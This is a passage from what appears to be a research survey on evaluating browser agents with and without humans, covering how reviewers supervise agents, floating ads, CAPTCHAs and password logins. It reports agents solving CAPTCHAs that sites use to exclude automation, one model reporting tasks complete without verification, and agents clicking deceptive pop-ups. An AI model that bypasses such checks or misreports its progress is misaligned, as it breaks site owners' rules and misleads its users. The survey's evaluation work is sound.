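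The comparison with people working alone also differs from a comparison with agent-only mode. The researchers counted a task as ended when the agent paused, because it had handed control back. By that standard, Operator on its own never fell for a pattern, and adding a person could only make it less safe. But with no user to take over after a pause, agent-only mode would have left five tasks incomplete.

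Participants often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This protected them even when they had not recognised the pattern. Stopping may be sensible, but the study does not report how many tasks it left unfinished.

Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Four looked only at the product Operator had chosen and missed manipulative claims about other products, and two inspected only the tab Operator had opened. The researchers call this attentional tunnelling. The recordings may also have shown participants fewer of the patterns, which may partly explain their lower awareness.

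### Errors that people miss when they review an agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the University of Washington, studied a more realistic situation, in which people review an agent's work after doing something else. They ran three studies, each with 12 technology-company employees. In one, participants used Magentic-UI on three tasks at once and could edit its plans or take over the browser.

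| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant cart | 1 of 9 |
| Find a website's tuna appetisers and save them to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Compare aquarium annual passes with daily tickets | 10 of 12 |

The human-agent teams got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, excluding runs that timed out or failed for technical reasons. This count was lenient. Only one of the ten results for the appetiser task was fully correct, but the researchers also accepted three reasonable alternatives and one result with an error that the participant considered acceptable.

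In the one wrong pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. In the aquarium task, the agent estimated a youth price in six runs because it could not find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. A measure of supervision therefore has to separate noticing an error from correcting it.

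The study did not test the agent working alone, so it does not show how many errors the participants prevented. It does show that letting them watch, edit and take over was not enough to make the results reliable. Participants were working on several tasks at once, which probably made errors easier to miss, but many of them expected to use the system that way.

The researchers then tried other ways to present a completed run. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

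For the final study, the team built an interface that linked requirements and assumptions to the evidence behind them. Participants judged eight answers, half with this interface and half with a version of the original one. In each condition, half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time when the participant found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
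| Confidence when the participant missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two of the 48 judgments in each condition. The effect size was 0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94), which is consistent with either a useful improvement or a loss. People appeared to find errors faster, with an effect of −0.65, but the interval of −1.54 to 0.12 includes zero. The increase in confidence when people missed an error was large, at 0.85, but its interval of 0.01 to 1.88 is also very wide.

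The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface may have made reviewing easier, but it appears to have raised accuracy only because participants no longer rejected two correct answers.

These were favourable conditions for finding mistakes. The participants knew their job was to judge the answer, had about five minutes for each one and could search the web themselves. Several said they would make less effort in everyday use, particularly when little was at stake.

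### Measuring real supervision

An approval log does not show whether a person examined each action. Hsu and colleagues propose classifying an agent by how people actually supervise it. If the settings require approval for every important action but the log shows that people approve reflexively, the agent should count as operating with less supervision. They recommend measures of actual supervision in a working draft but do not test them on reviewers.

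| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | rejected proposals / all proposals | Can be low because the agent is good or because the person is careless |
| Approval latency | time from the request to the decision | Includes time when the person is away |
| Detection rate | planted errors rejected / planted errors shown | Frequent errors can make people unusually alert |
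| False rejection rate | correct proposals rejected / correct proposals shown | Depends on a clear definition of a correct proposal |
| Time to competent control | time from the request to the person's first correct action | Requires a judgment about which action is correct |

The same rejection rate can result from good or poor supervision. If a person rejects 5 of 100 proposals and those are the only wrong ones, the supervision is perfect. If 20 proposals are wrong, the person has caught at most a quarter of them. If the five rejected proposals are all correct, the person has prevented no harm and delayed the task.

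Approval latency is most useful at the extremes. A person who approves a page of terms after one second has not read it, but someone who takes two minutes may have spent 110 seconds of that in another window. Researchers should therefore report the distribution of times and, if possible, record when the request was visible on the person's screen.

Planted errors give the most direct evidence, because the researcher knows the right decision. They should appear among correct proposals, and the system must block any harmful action the person approves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers a useful design in which each participant judged 18 actions by an assistant. Eleven were necessary for the task and seven went beyond what it required. A participant who rejected five of the seven excessive actions and one of the 11 necessary ones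 would have a detection rate of 71% and a false rejection rate of 9%. Rejecting all 18 would raise both rates to 100% and prevent the assistant from doing the task.

A coding experiment shows why detection is a better measure than confidence or activity. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect that the available tests did not catch. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the cases where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

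Participants made at least one additional check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but a relevant check produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. In five of those, the participant did not understand what the evidence meant. Counting checks would therefore have greatly overstated the quality of supervision. Participants also spent longer on tasks in which they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), but some of that time went into the repair.

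The experiment also suggests that vigilance fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and reviewing code differs from watching a browser. Even so, a test in which a third of the proposals are wrong may overstate how well people supervise an agent that rarely fails. Planted errors should be rare enough that people do not expect them, so measuring detection takes many more proposals.

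Approval measures do not show whether a person can take over competently. Suppose an agent asks for help with a date filter. The person opens the browser after 5 seconds, selects the wrong menu, reads what the agent has already entered and sets the filter correctly after 40 seconds. The person has control after 5 seconds but does not have competent control until 40 seconds. A short takeover time could therefore show only that the person responded quickly, not that they understood the problem.

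A similar check is needed when the person hands control back to the agent, which should continue from the changed page without repeating or undoing their work. Three of the 12 people in Magentic-UI's user study complained that the system had not incorporated their changes to its plan. A researcher can record whether the agent's next actions preserve the person's correction and whether the correction is still in place at the end of the run.

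## Floating ads and banners

Agents are allowed to close floating ads, so this obstacle tests their ability. *AgentHeal* (2026), a benchmark of how agents respond to blocked pages, similarly separates distractions that an agent can dismiss from barriers such as login walls, CAPTCHAs and paywalls. An agent that fails to read the text under an ad may not have noticed that anything was missing, may not have found the close button, or may not have managed to click it. A better agent could do all three without help.

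### How an ad covers a page

A floating ad stays at a fixed position in the browser window, in a layer above the rest of the page. Text under the ad doesn't appear in a screenshot, but it is usually still in the page's code, unless the site loads it only after the visitor closes the ad.

When an ad covers part of a page, an agent that works from screenshots may treat the visible part as the whole page and so not look for a close button. Even if it recognises the ad, the button may be hard to find because it is tiny, pale grey on white, or missing for the first five seconds. A click that just misses the button can open the advertiser's site. The ad can also appear just after the agent takes a screenshot, so that a click meant for a search box hits the ad.

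An agent that reads page code can often extract a paragraph covered by an ad, but the ad can cause problems when the agent has to click something. The browser sends a click to the top element at that point, so an ad can block a button that is present in the code. The ad's close button can also be hard to identify in the code, for example if it is an icon without a label or sits in an iframe, a separate page embedded in the first.

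Many agents receive both the page's code and a screenshot, but they still have to work out that an ad in the screenshot is why a button in the code does not respond.

### The BBC banner test

Users' comments on agents' individual steps on the BrowserArena platform showed that pop-up banners were a recurring problem. Anupam and colleagues then built a separate test of 80 tasks on the BBC website, such as listing the day's top ten headlines. They chose the site because it reliably showed their agents a privacy banner.

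Five models attempted the tasks through Browser Use. Each received a numbered list of the page's elements, and all except DeepSeek-R1, which cannot process images, also received a screenshot. One of the five, o4-mini, then read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had noticed a banner, closed it, and stated that it had completed the task.

The paper's appendix gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of runs out of 80:

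| Model | Noticed the banner | Closed it | Noticed but did not close it | Reported the task complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 6 | 74 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 14 | 65 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 73 | 13 | 60 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 2 | 41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

The four models with screenshots noticed the banner in 275 of 320 runs but closed it in only 35. R1 never recognised the banner, yet it reported more completed tasks than those four combined.

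Anupam and colleagues conclude that R1 misleads users about closing banners and cannot tell that its task is incomplete. The evidence is weak, because they counted a task as completed whenever the agent said so, without checking the answers. Browser Use lets an agent extract a page's content, so R1 may have read the headlines correctly with the banner still open. R1 ranked first in the user votes on BrowserArena's main set of 109 tasks, which suggests that its lack of screenshots was not a general handicap.

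Closing the banner was also a poor predictor of whether the other models reported success. Llama closed 14 banners and reported completing three tasks, while o4-mini closed 13 and reported completing 19.

If hybrid mode relies on the agent to ask for help, the person can only deal with banners that the agent notices. Claude had reason to ask in 74 runs and Gemini in 41, but Gemini overlooked the banner in another 37. R1 would never have asked. It needed no help if its answers were correct, but if they were wrong, the user would have received 43 false completions.

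AgentBay's success rate rose from 27% when the agent worked alone to 97% in hybrid mode. If the agent would still have failed 73% of the time without help, it must have asked for help and then succeeded in about 96% of those cases (70/73). An agent that missed ads as often as Gemini missed the BBC banner could not have done this. If AgentBay's figures are accurate, its agent nearly always detected that it was stuck, and its main difficulty was getting past the ad.

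### Newer tests with pop-ups and clutter

The BBC test always includes the banner, so it cannot show how many tasks the agents would have completed without it. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 149 tasks with and without disruptive pop-ups on ten purpose-built websites. The agents received screenshots and page code and could take up to 100 steps. Scripts checked which checkpoints they reached in each task, so the scores include partial progress.

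| | Checkpoints passed, clean site | Checkpoints passed, with pop-ups | Extra steps with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4% | 50.3% | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3% | 49.0% | 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5% | 45.2% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5% | 39.8% | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 42.3% | 14.3 |
| People | 100% | 100% | 2.7 |

The average score across the eight models tested fell from about 54% to 43%. The human participants were computer-science graduate students, and their perfect scores are best read as evidence that the tasks remained solvable.

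AgentBay also used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In StressWeb, pop-ups lowered the model's score by about a fifth, which seems mild next to its 27% success rate in AgentBay. The two tests measure different things, and AgentBay had no runs without ads, so some of its failures might have happened on a clear page too.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on copies of real websites. Four of its five web agents ran on GPT-5.5 and the fifth on Claude Opus 4.8. The 39 web disturbances included large cookie banners, videos playing over the page, very small close buttons and transparent frames that intercept clicks. Each agent had three attempts at a task, with at most ten steps per attempt, and a task counted as completed if any attempt succeeded.

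All five agents did worse with the disturbances, losing between 14% and 43% of their original success rate. The best agent's success rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%.

The results for visual disturbances are relevant to the difference between code and screenshots. These disturbances include banners and overlays, but also changes such as pale or cramped text.

| Agent | What it works from | Relative loss under visual disturbances |
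|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Tool output, no screenshots | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshots | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshots | 10.1% |
| WebVoyager | Labelled screenshots and element text | 20.0% |
| Browser Use | Page code and screenshots | 41.4% |

Having two views of the page did not guarantee better results. Wu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents clicking on screen positions may cope better than those that must first pick an element from a list. They treat this as exploratory because the agents differ in many other ways. OpenManus's results are evidence against the idea that an agent needs screenshots to cope with visual clutter.

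Small close buttons caused the longest detours among tasks that an agent completed both with and without the disturbance. Turning the undisturbed sequence of actions into the disturbed one would take 1.6 edits per step of the undisturbed run. The 172 web tasks were spread over many types of disturbance, so the result for any one type probably rests on only a few tasks.

A cleaner test of the value of screenshots gives them to a model in one condition and withholds them in another. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 934 tasks from a system that adds pop-up ads, cookie banners and network delays to its generated websites. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 75.9% of tasks with screenshots and page code, and on 59.2% with code alone. The gap reflects all the ways screenshots help, including with charts and images, so it does not isolate the effect of ads. But the model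 could still do many tasks on such sites without screenshots.

The effect of clutter also varies between models. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) surrounded interactive puzzles with irrelevant or deceptive content. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 90.0% to 79.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 73.8% to 65.8%, while GPT-5.4's stayed at about 70%.

### When the click is the harm

Failing to close an ordinary ad mostly wastes time, but clicking a deceptive pop-up can itself do damage. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) report in *WAREX* that agents typically handled harmless pop-ups with a close button correctly, although they give no figures. They then added to 112 tasks a pop-up that promised free bitcoin to anyone who clicked "Accept", but the button led to an unrelated site.

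| Model | Clicked "Accept" | Reported at the start that the task was impossible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 110 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 109 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 97 | 15 |

The two outcomes account for all 112 tasks with each model, so no agent appears to have closed the pop-up. The pop-up may not have had a working close button, in which case the agents had to choose between clicking and giving up. Even so, some agents carried on after the click as if nothing had happened. One that was supposed to shop for a laptop typed "laptop" into the search bar of the prank site.

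These models are old, but RealGUINoise found related problems with newer ones. In one run, an agent looking for a white dress clicked a deceptive banner, landed on a page that said it had been hijacked, and ran out of steps before finishing. Claude Computer Use lost little of its success rate under visual disturbances, but across all disturbances, the share of its runs without an unsafe action or consequence fell from 98.6% to 78.6%.

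A person on call offers little protection against a floating ad, because an agent that mistakes the "Accept" button for a way past the ad has no reason to ask for help. If the agent accepts the bitcoin offer, then returns to the task and completes it, the run is an unsafe success, so the test should count harmful clicks separately from task completion.

Some ads look like part of the page. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) classifies both pop-up ads and disguised ads as manipulative designs. In one of its tasks, a fake "Start building your pizza" button is marked "Sponsored", and clicking it counts as a failure. With cookie banners, choosing "Accept all" clears the page but also consents to tracking, so the researcher has to decide beforehand whether that counts as a success.

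### Removing the ad without a person

AgentBay did not test whether ordinary software could remove the ad. The agent succeeded 27% of the time alone and 97% with a person, but it is unclear how much of that 70-point gap requires a person. If an ad blocker raised the agent's success rate to a hypothetical 90%, a person would add only 7 points.

An ad blocker stops the browser from loading known advertising content or hides elements that match its rules. It needs no attention from the agent or the user during the run, but it may leave a site's own newsletter pop-up in place, and some sites block visitors who use an ad blocker. It may also miss an ad made for the test, so a fair comparison should include real ads or copies that match the blocker's rules.

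A reader view extracts an article's main text and hides the rest of the page. This suits AgentBay's task of reading text under an ad, but it helps little with filling in a form, because the form may disappear along with the ad. A tool that extracts text from the page's code has similar strengths and limits. For tasks that require clicking, a better tool would identify the element covering the button.

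Developers can also improve how the agent handles pop-ups. *PrecogUI* (2026) describes an agent that classifies system pop-ups, chooses the safest option, such as "Close" or "Deny", and resumes the task only once the pop-up has visibly gone. *AgentHijack* (2026) gives an example in which a modified agent no longer makes unnecessary clicks when a pop-up appears. Either approach could serve as another agent-only condition.

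### What a fair scenario must vary

A single ad design tests only some of the possible failures. At least five features should vary:

| Feature | Variants | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Over the text, over a needed button, or in an empty margin | Whether the agent deals with ads that matter and ignores those that do not |
| Timing | On loading, after several seconds, or just before a click | Whether the agent notices that the page has changed |
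| Close button | Large and labelled, tiny, delayed, or fake | Whether it can find the right button and hit it |
| Reappearance | Never, after scrolling, or on every page | Whether it checks again after closing the ad |
| Covered text | Already in the code, or loaded after the ad closes | Whether it can read the text without closing the ad |

An ad that reappears can also require more human effort. If it returns on each of six pages, the person may have to take over six times, while an ad blocker could remove it every time without interrupting anyone.

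Every variant should leave the task solvable. *ENVS* (2026) applies this rule when it adds notifications, dialogs and partly covered windows to desktop tasks, so interruptions may distract or delay the agent but never block success. Researchers can check that the tasks are solvable by having people attempt them first. They should also run each task without the ad, and show the same ad in every mode. Guo and colleagues used a browser extension to insert identical designs into live websites, which gave them both realistic pages and control over the obstacle.

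Evaluations should report results for covered text separately for each variant. An agent that reads a page's code but never closes an ad could pass every task in which the text is already in the code and fail every task in which it is not. With equal numbers of both, the agent would score 50%, although it would need a person only for the tasks it failed.

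## CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is a test that websites use to establish whether a human is present. Sites put these tests in front of steps such as creating an account, logging in or submitting a form, where automated programs could otherwise set up fake accounts, send spam or copy content in bulk. Unlike closing a floating ad, passing a CAPTCHA may therefore break a site's rules, even if it lets an agent complete its user's task.

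CAPTCHAs have changed as software has become able to pass them. Early ones showed distorted text, later ones had visitors pick out objects in a grid of photographs, and many now involve dragging a slider or solving a small logic puzzle. Some sites also check how visitors move the mouse and how long they take, so a correct answer isn't always enough.

### Obstacle or refusal

People who build web agents tend to see CAPTCHAs as an obstacle. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorCAPTCHA*, describe them as a major barrier to full automation and consider solving them essential for agents to be widely used. This view is strongest when a user asks an agent to download an invoice from the user's own account. The user is entitled to the invoice and could have passed the CAPTCHA themselves, and a single download does none of the harm the CAPTCHA is there to prevent.

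The opposing view is that a site that uses a CAPTCHA is refusing all automated access, no matter who sent the agent. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, design puzzles to keep agents out, and they regard even a 50% pass rate for machines as a critical failure. A site can't easily distinguish an assistant fetching one invoice from a program trying out stolen passwords, so a test that admits the assistant will probably admit the other program too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may be a particular burden for people with disabilities, which is a reason to make some exception for assistants.

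Much of the disagreement is about who can give permission. Users can authorise an agent to act in their accounts, but they cannot waive a condition the site sets for visitors. The second view is therefore stronger where a site's terms prohibit automated access, and the first is more plausible where the site accepts agents and uses CAPTCHAs only against bulk traffic. Wu, Hu and colleagues do not defend bypassing CAPTCHAs in general either. They warn that others could misuse their work for unauthorised access, and plan to share the dataset only under an agreement that prohibits such misuse.

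OpenAI offers agents that run into CAPTCHAs on other companies' websites. It also uses CAPTCHAs to limit bots and spam, according to its *CAPTCHAs in ChatGPT*.

Human takeover only partly resolves the conflict. When a person solves a CAPTCHA and hands back control, the agent continues browsing past a check that a human passed. That is acceptable if the site only requires a person at that point. If the site bans all automated browsing, the agent's next click still breaks the rule. Researchers should therefore find out the site's rule before the test, or use a test site with a stated rule.

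### How the same runs score under each view

Suppose a CAPTCHA appears in each of 100 runs, and every run succeeds if its CAPTCHA is solved. The agent can solve 60% of the CAPTCHAs, and a person can solve 90% of those the agent hands over. The agent can either try first and ask for help if it fails, or always ask without trying.

| Agent's policy | Mode | Tasks completed | CAPTCHAs solved by the agent | CAPTCHAs solved by the person |
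|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try first | Agent-only | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Try first | Hybrid | 96 | 60 | 36 |
| Always stop | Agent-only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stop | Hybrid | 90 | 0 | 90 |

If the CAPTCHA is only an obstacle, trying first is the better policy, and the person adds 36 percentage points. If the site requires a human to solve it, the agent's 60 solutions are unsafe successes. Always stopping is then the better policy, and the person adds 90 points, although the agent completes six fewer tasks in hybrid mode than when it tries first. A site that prohibits even attempts would also have grounds to reject the 36 tasks the person helped complete under the first policy, because the agent had tried each of those CAPTCHAs before asking.

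AgentBay's agent tried to solve CAPTCHAs itself before calling on a person. If an agent's attempt at a CAPTCHA counts as a breach, AgentBay's success rates of 64% for the agent alone and 95% in hybrid mode include an unknown number of breaches.

### What browser agents do when they meet a CAPTCHA

In their documents, developers mostly favour stopping the agent at a CAPTCHA. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* (July 2026 version), a task may stop if a website presents a CAPTCHA or blocks automated access, and ChatGPT can return the page for the user to review. Google's and Amazon's guides also leave CAPTCHAs to a person, whereas Magentic-UI lets its agents try first.

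An agent's behaviour at a CAPTCHA can differ from what its developer intended. BGR's *Watch ChatGPT's Operator AI Agent Solve A CAPTCHA Like A Human* explains that Operator, OpenAI's earlier web agent, had a safeguard against moving past CAPTCHAs without human control. In 2025, however, a Reddit user posted screenshots of the newer ChatGPT agent ticking an "I am not a robot" box while it filled in a web form, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT agent casually brushes aside 'I am not a robot' captcha*. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025), calls the episode a credible future risk to online security, but notes that nobody had independently verified it or confirmed any harm.

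Ticking the box was a small step in filling in the user's form, but it may also have been the kind of automated visit that the site used the box to prevent. One set of screenshots can't show how often the agent does this, so a comparison should record what the agent does in each run rather than assume that it follows its documentation.

### How often agents pass

The HLL benchmark of Song, Su and colleagues covers ten types of CAPTCHA, including distorted text, sliders, jigsaws and icons that the agent must click in order. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average of the eight models on clean pages, at 90.0%, but passed only 55.5% of the tests with ordered icons.

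Song, Su and colleagues also made five of the types harder, for example by requiring more precise movements. For eight types, they checked the agent's recorded actions and counted a correct answer only if the clicks or drags behind it were plausible. The table compares each variant with the ordinary version of the same types.

| Model | Five types, ordinary | Same five, harder | Eight types, answer only | Same eight, actions also checked |
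|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |

Checking the actions lowered Claude's score by 64 points and moved it from first place to third. Song, Su and colleagues do not say how many puzzles each score is based on, so small differences may not mean much, but drops of this size are hard to attribute to chance.

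*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on nine of the HLL types and checked their actions. GPT-5.5 passed between 26.7% and 66.7% of the tests, depending on which of three existing agent frameworks controlled the browser, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed between 23.3% and 61.1%. In the team's own framework, the two models passed 80.0% and 75.6%, respectively. The pass rate therefore depends on the framework as well as the model.

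With the best of the three existing frameworks, GPT-5.5 gave a correct answer that the test rejected in 13 of 90 tasks. It passed about 60 others, so it found the right answer in at least 73, or 81%. A person who took over in one of those 13 cases would only need to have their actions accepted, not to be better at the puzzle.

Newer tests also cover more types of puzzle. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CaptchaArena*, gave agents and two human annotators the same 4,000 puzzles, 200 of each of 20 types, through the same interface. The results varied enormously by type:

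| Type of puzzle | People | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold down a button | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Select matching pictures in a grid | 65.5% | 62.5% | 39.5% | 64.0% |
| Place a dot | 100% | 63.0% | 15.5% | 88.5% |
| Add up dice | 83.0% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Slide a piece into position | 99.5% | 40.0% | 16.5% | 13.5% |
| **All 20 types** | **94.1%** | **69.2%** | **55.6%** | **49.4%** |

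A single success rate for CAPTCHAs depends heavily on the mix of puzzles. If a comparison used only picture grids, letting a person take over from GPT-5.4 would appear to make almost no difference, but on sliding-piece puzzles it could raise the success rate by as much as 86 percentage points.

Wu, Hu and colleagues chose their mix of CAPTCHAs to resemble the mix on the web. They found CAPTCHAs on 2,095 websites, sorted them into 18 types, and assembled 1,000 puzzles. Their overall score weights each type by how often a visitor following links at random would meet it. Two kinds of picture grid make up 71% of the weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 64.3% of the tests with nine-picture grids but 14.7% of those with 16-square grids. Its overall score was 40.2%.

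Claude Sonnet 4 scored 7.8% in an agent that selects numbered page elements and 23.6% in one that clicks on screen positions. The first kind of agent cannot click on part of an image, so it scored zero on six CAPTCHA types whatever the model. Claude's 7.8% also depends on how the types are weighted, and would be about 19% if all 18 counted equally. Because these are 2025 models, the scores are better evidence of how an agent's design affects results than of current ability.

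Agents have improved on older types of puzzle. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a best agent score of 40.0% on 20 types, against 93.3% for people. CaptchaArena uses the same 20 types with new puzzles and a different interface. People scored almost the same on it, but the best of the three commercial models reached 69.2%, and a small model that the researchers trained on such puzzles reached 71.7%.

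Sites can respond with new CAPTCHA designs. Liu and colleagues created 27 types, on which the best agent, built on GPT-5.2, passed only 8 of 135 tests (5.9%). Leading models had passed 80–100% on some older types. The new score is low partly because the team kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash passed less than 30% of a pilot set and people passed more than 90%.

With Claude Opus 4.5, three agent frameworks scored 0%, 1.5% and 4.4% on the same 135 puzzles, a difference of six puzzles between the lowest and highest. In the paper's main results, Claude scored 3.0% with the framework that scored 1.5% here, so the ranking of the frameworks is uncertain.

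The models in all these tests had successors by December 2026, and current agents may well pass more often.

### How often people pass

The human success rate also varies between groups of people. Liu and colleagues tested two groups on their 27 new CAPTCHA types. People with a computer-science background passed 98.8% of 268 trials and took 31 seconds on average. Eight people without that background passed 85.2% of 216 trials.

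If an agent handed every CAPTCHA to a person, the same agent's pass rate would be 13.6 points lower with the second group than with the first. Technical background may not explain the whole gap, because the second group also varied widely in age. Its lowest score, 66.7%, came from a participant in their eighties, while two participants aged 10–20 with only primary education each scored 88.9%. The study can't establish an effect of age from one person in their eighties, but its results show that a few technically experienced colleagues don't represent a range of users well.

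Solving times also varied. The first group, which had no time limit, averaged 121 seconds on a puzzle that involved matching views of a wireframe, about four times its overall average. A one-minute limit on takeovers could turn many correct solutions of that puzzle into failures.

People's success also depends on the type of puzzle, as the picture grids in CaptchaArena show, so a comparison should report who took part and which puzzles they received.

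### Why both modes need the same browser and network

A visitor's connection and browser can affect whether a CAPTCHA appears. OpenAI advises ChatGPT users who constantly see CAPTCHAs to check for a VPN, which routes traffic through another network, and for browser extensions or unusual settings. Song, Su and colleagues note that a site may add a CAPTCHA when traffic resembles that of an automated program.

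When Wu, Hu and colleagues collected their puzzles, ordinary attempts to register or log in sometimes triggered no CAPTCHA. They used agents to explore the sites, partly because this made CAPTCHAs more likely to appear. A person working alone may therefore meet fewer CAPTCHAs than an agent doing the same task.

If a researcher runs the agent on a cloud server and the human-only baseline on a laptop at home, the agent might receive a series of CAPTCHAs while the person receives none. The person would then seem better at handling CAPTCHAs without having solved any. A similar problem arises in hybrid mode if the person continues the task in their own browser instead of taking over the agent's.

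If a site flags the agent as a bot, it may also block a person who shares the agent's browser. Two of the 12 participants in the user study by Mozannar and colleagues could not pass CAPTCHAs even after they took over from the agent. The study does not establish why. The participants may have made mistakes, or the site may have flagged the browser, the network or the agent's earlier actions, in which case a correct human answer would not have helped.

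For a fair comparison, both modes should use the same browser version, settings, network address and type of account. Each run should start from a fresh session, and the researcher should alternate the modes, since several failed attempts in one run could make the site more likely to flag the next as suspicious. It would also be useful to have people do the tasks without the agent, both in its browser and in their own. If they pass, say, 95% of the CAPTCHAs in their own browser and 75% in the agent's, much of the difficulty probably comes from the browser setup rather than the puzzle.

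A test site that the researchers control avoids most of these problems and doesn't breach another site's rules. HLL and CaptchaArena both use this approach. But their puzzles don't reproduce the full range of signals that a live site may use, so their results show how well an agent handles the puzzle, not how often a live site would let it through.

### Recording the outcome

A plain pass rate hides who solved the CAPTCHA and whether the agent respected the site's rule. Five categories keep these apart:

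| Outcome | Definition | If the CAPTCHA is an obstacle | If it is a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped and asked | The agent asked for help, but the CAPTCHA remained unsolved | Failure | Safe but incomplete |
| Solved by the person | A person passed it during a takeover | The task can continue | Acceptable only if the site lets the agent continue |
| Solved by the agent | The agent passed it without human help | The task can continue | Rule breach |
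| Went to another site | The agent looked for the same thing elsewhere | Depends on the result | Acceptable if the other site allows agents |
| Gave up | The agent ended the run without asking | Failure | Safe but incomplete |

The researcher should record task success separately. The number of attempts the agent made before asking for help also matters, both under the site's rule and because the person may be left with a harder puzzle or a blocked session.

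In agent-only mode, an agent that stops at a CAPTCHA to ask for help counts as unsuccessful, just like one that gives up. When a person is on call, only the agent that asks gives them a chance to help it finish the task.

An agent blocked by a CAPTCHA should be particularly careful about switching to another site, because the answer there may be worse. One participant in the Magentic-UI study noticed that the agent was looking for aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website, and decided to trust it anyway. The study does not mention a CAPTCHA in this case, but an agent that leaves a blocked site could cause the same problem. It should at least tell the user that the information came from a different source.

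The report should include the number of runs in each mode in which a CAPTCHA appeared. Suppose every CAPTCHA blocks the task and nothing else goes wrong. If CAPTCHAs appear in 50 of 100 agent-only runs but only 20 of 100 hybrid runs, the hybrid success rate will be 30 percentage points higher even if the person never intervenes.

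## Password entry

A password field is usually an ordinary text box, so an agent that can type a delivery address can also type a password. It fails to log in because nobody has given it the password, or because its developer doesn't allow it to sign in. Password entry therefore tests whether the agent has access and authority. A skilled person would also fail to log in to a stranger's account without the password.

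AgentBay deliberately leaves the agent-only cell for passwords blank, since the agent had no password to enter. Piao and colleagues conclude that password input requires "100% human participation", but this does not follow from the test. Hybrid mode's reported 100% shows only that people could type passwords they knew. The agent might have logged in every time if it had been given the password, and hybrid mode would have scored 0% if the people had not known it either.

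A product's rules can have the same effect. In July 2026, OpenAI's cloud browser for ChatGPT did not accept credentials, and a task stopped if the website required a login. OpenAI has since added a sign-in form. A test of tasks that require a login would have recorded only failures before the change and probably some successes after it, even with the same model.

People cannot always log in either. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes one user's mixed results with OpenAI's system. Some websites' security measures blocked the login. At other times, the agent asked the user to take over, but the screen froze or the login panel didn't appear. AgentBay's 100% may therefore depend on websites that don't block the login and on a reliable connection.

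### Giving both modes the same access

A meaningful comparison needs a disposable test account, so that the researcher can safely give its password to either the agent or the person. The agent then does the same follow-up task, such as downloading an invoice, under four conditions:

- The agent has the password in its instructions.
- A person types the password when the agent asks.
- A password manager fills in the password without showing it to the agent.
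- The browser is already signed in.

The difference between the first two conditions shows how much the person adds once both have access. On a simple login form, it may be close to zero. The signed-in condition shows how well the agent does the rest of the task. If it downloads the right invoice in 80% of runs when already signed in and 78% after a person types the password, the handoff lowers the success rate by about 2 percentage points, and most of the failures are unrelated to logging in.

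The password manager can work in autonomous or hybrid mode. If the user approves each login, the run is hybrid. If the user gave permission beforehand, the agent can log in without any human action during the run.

### Four ways to sign in

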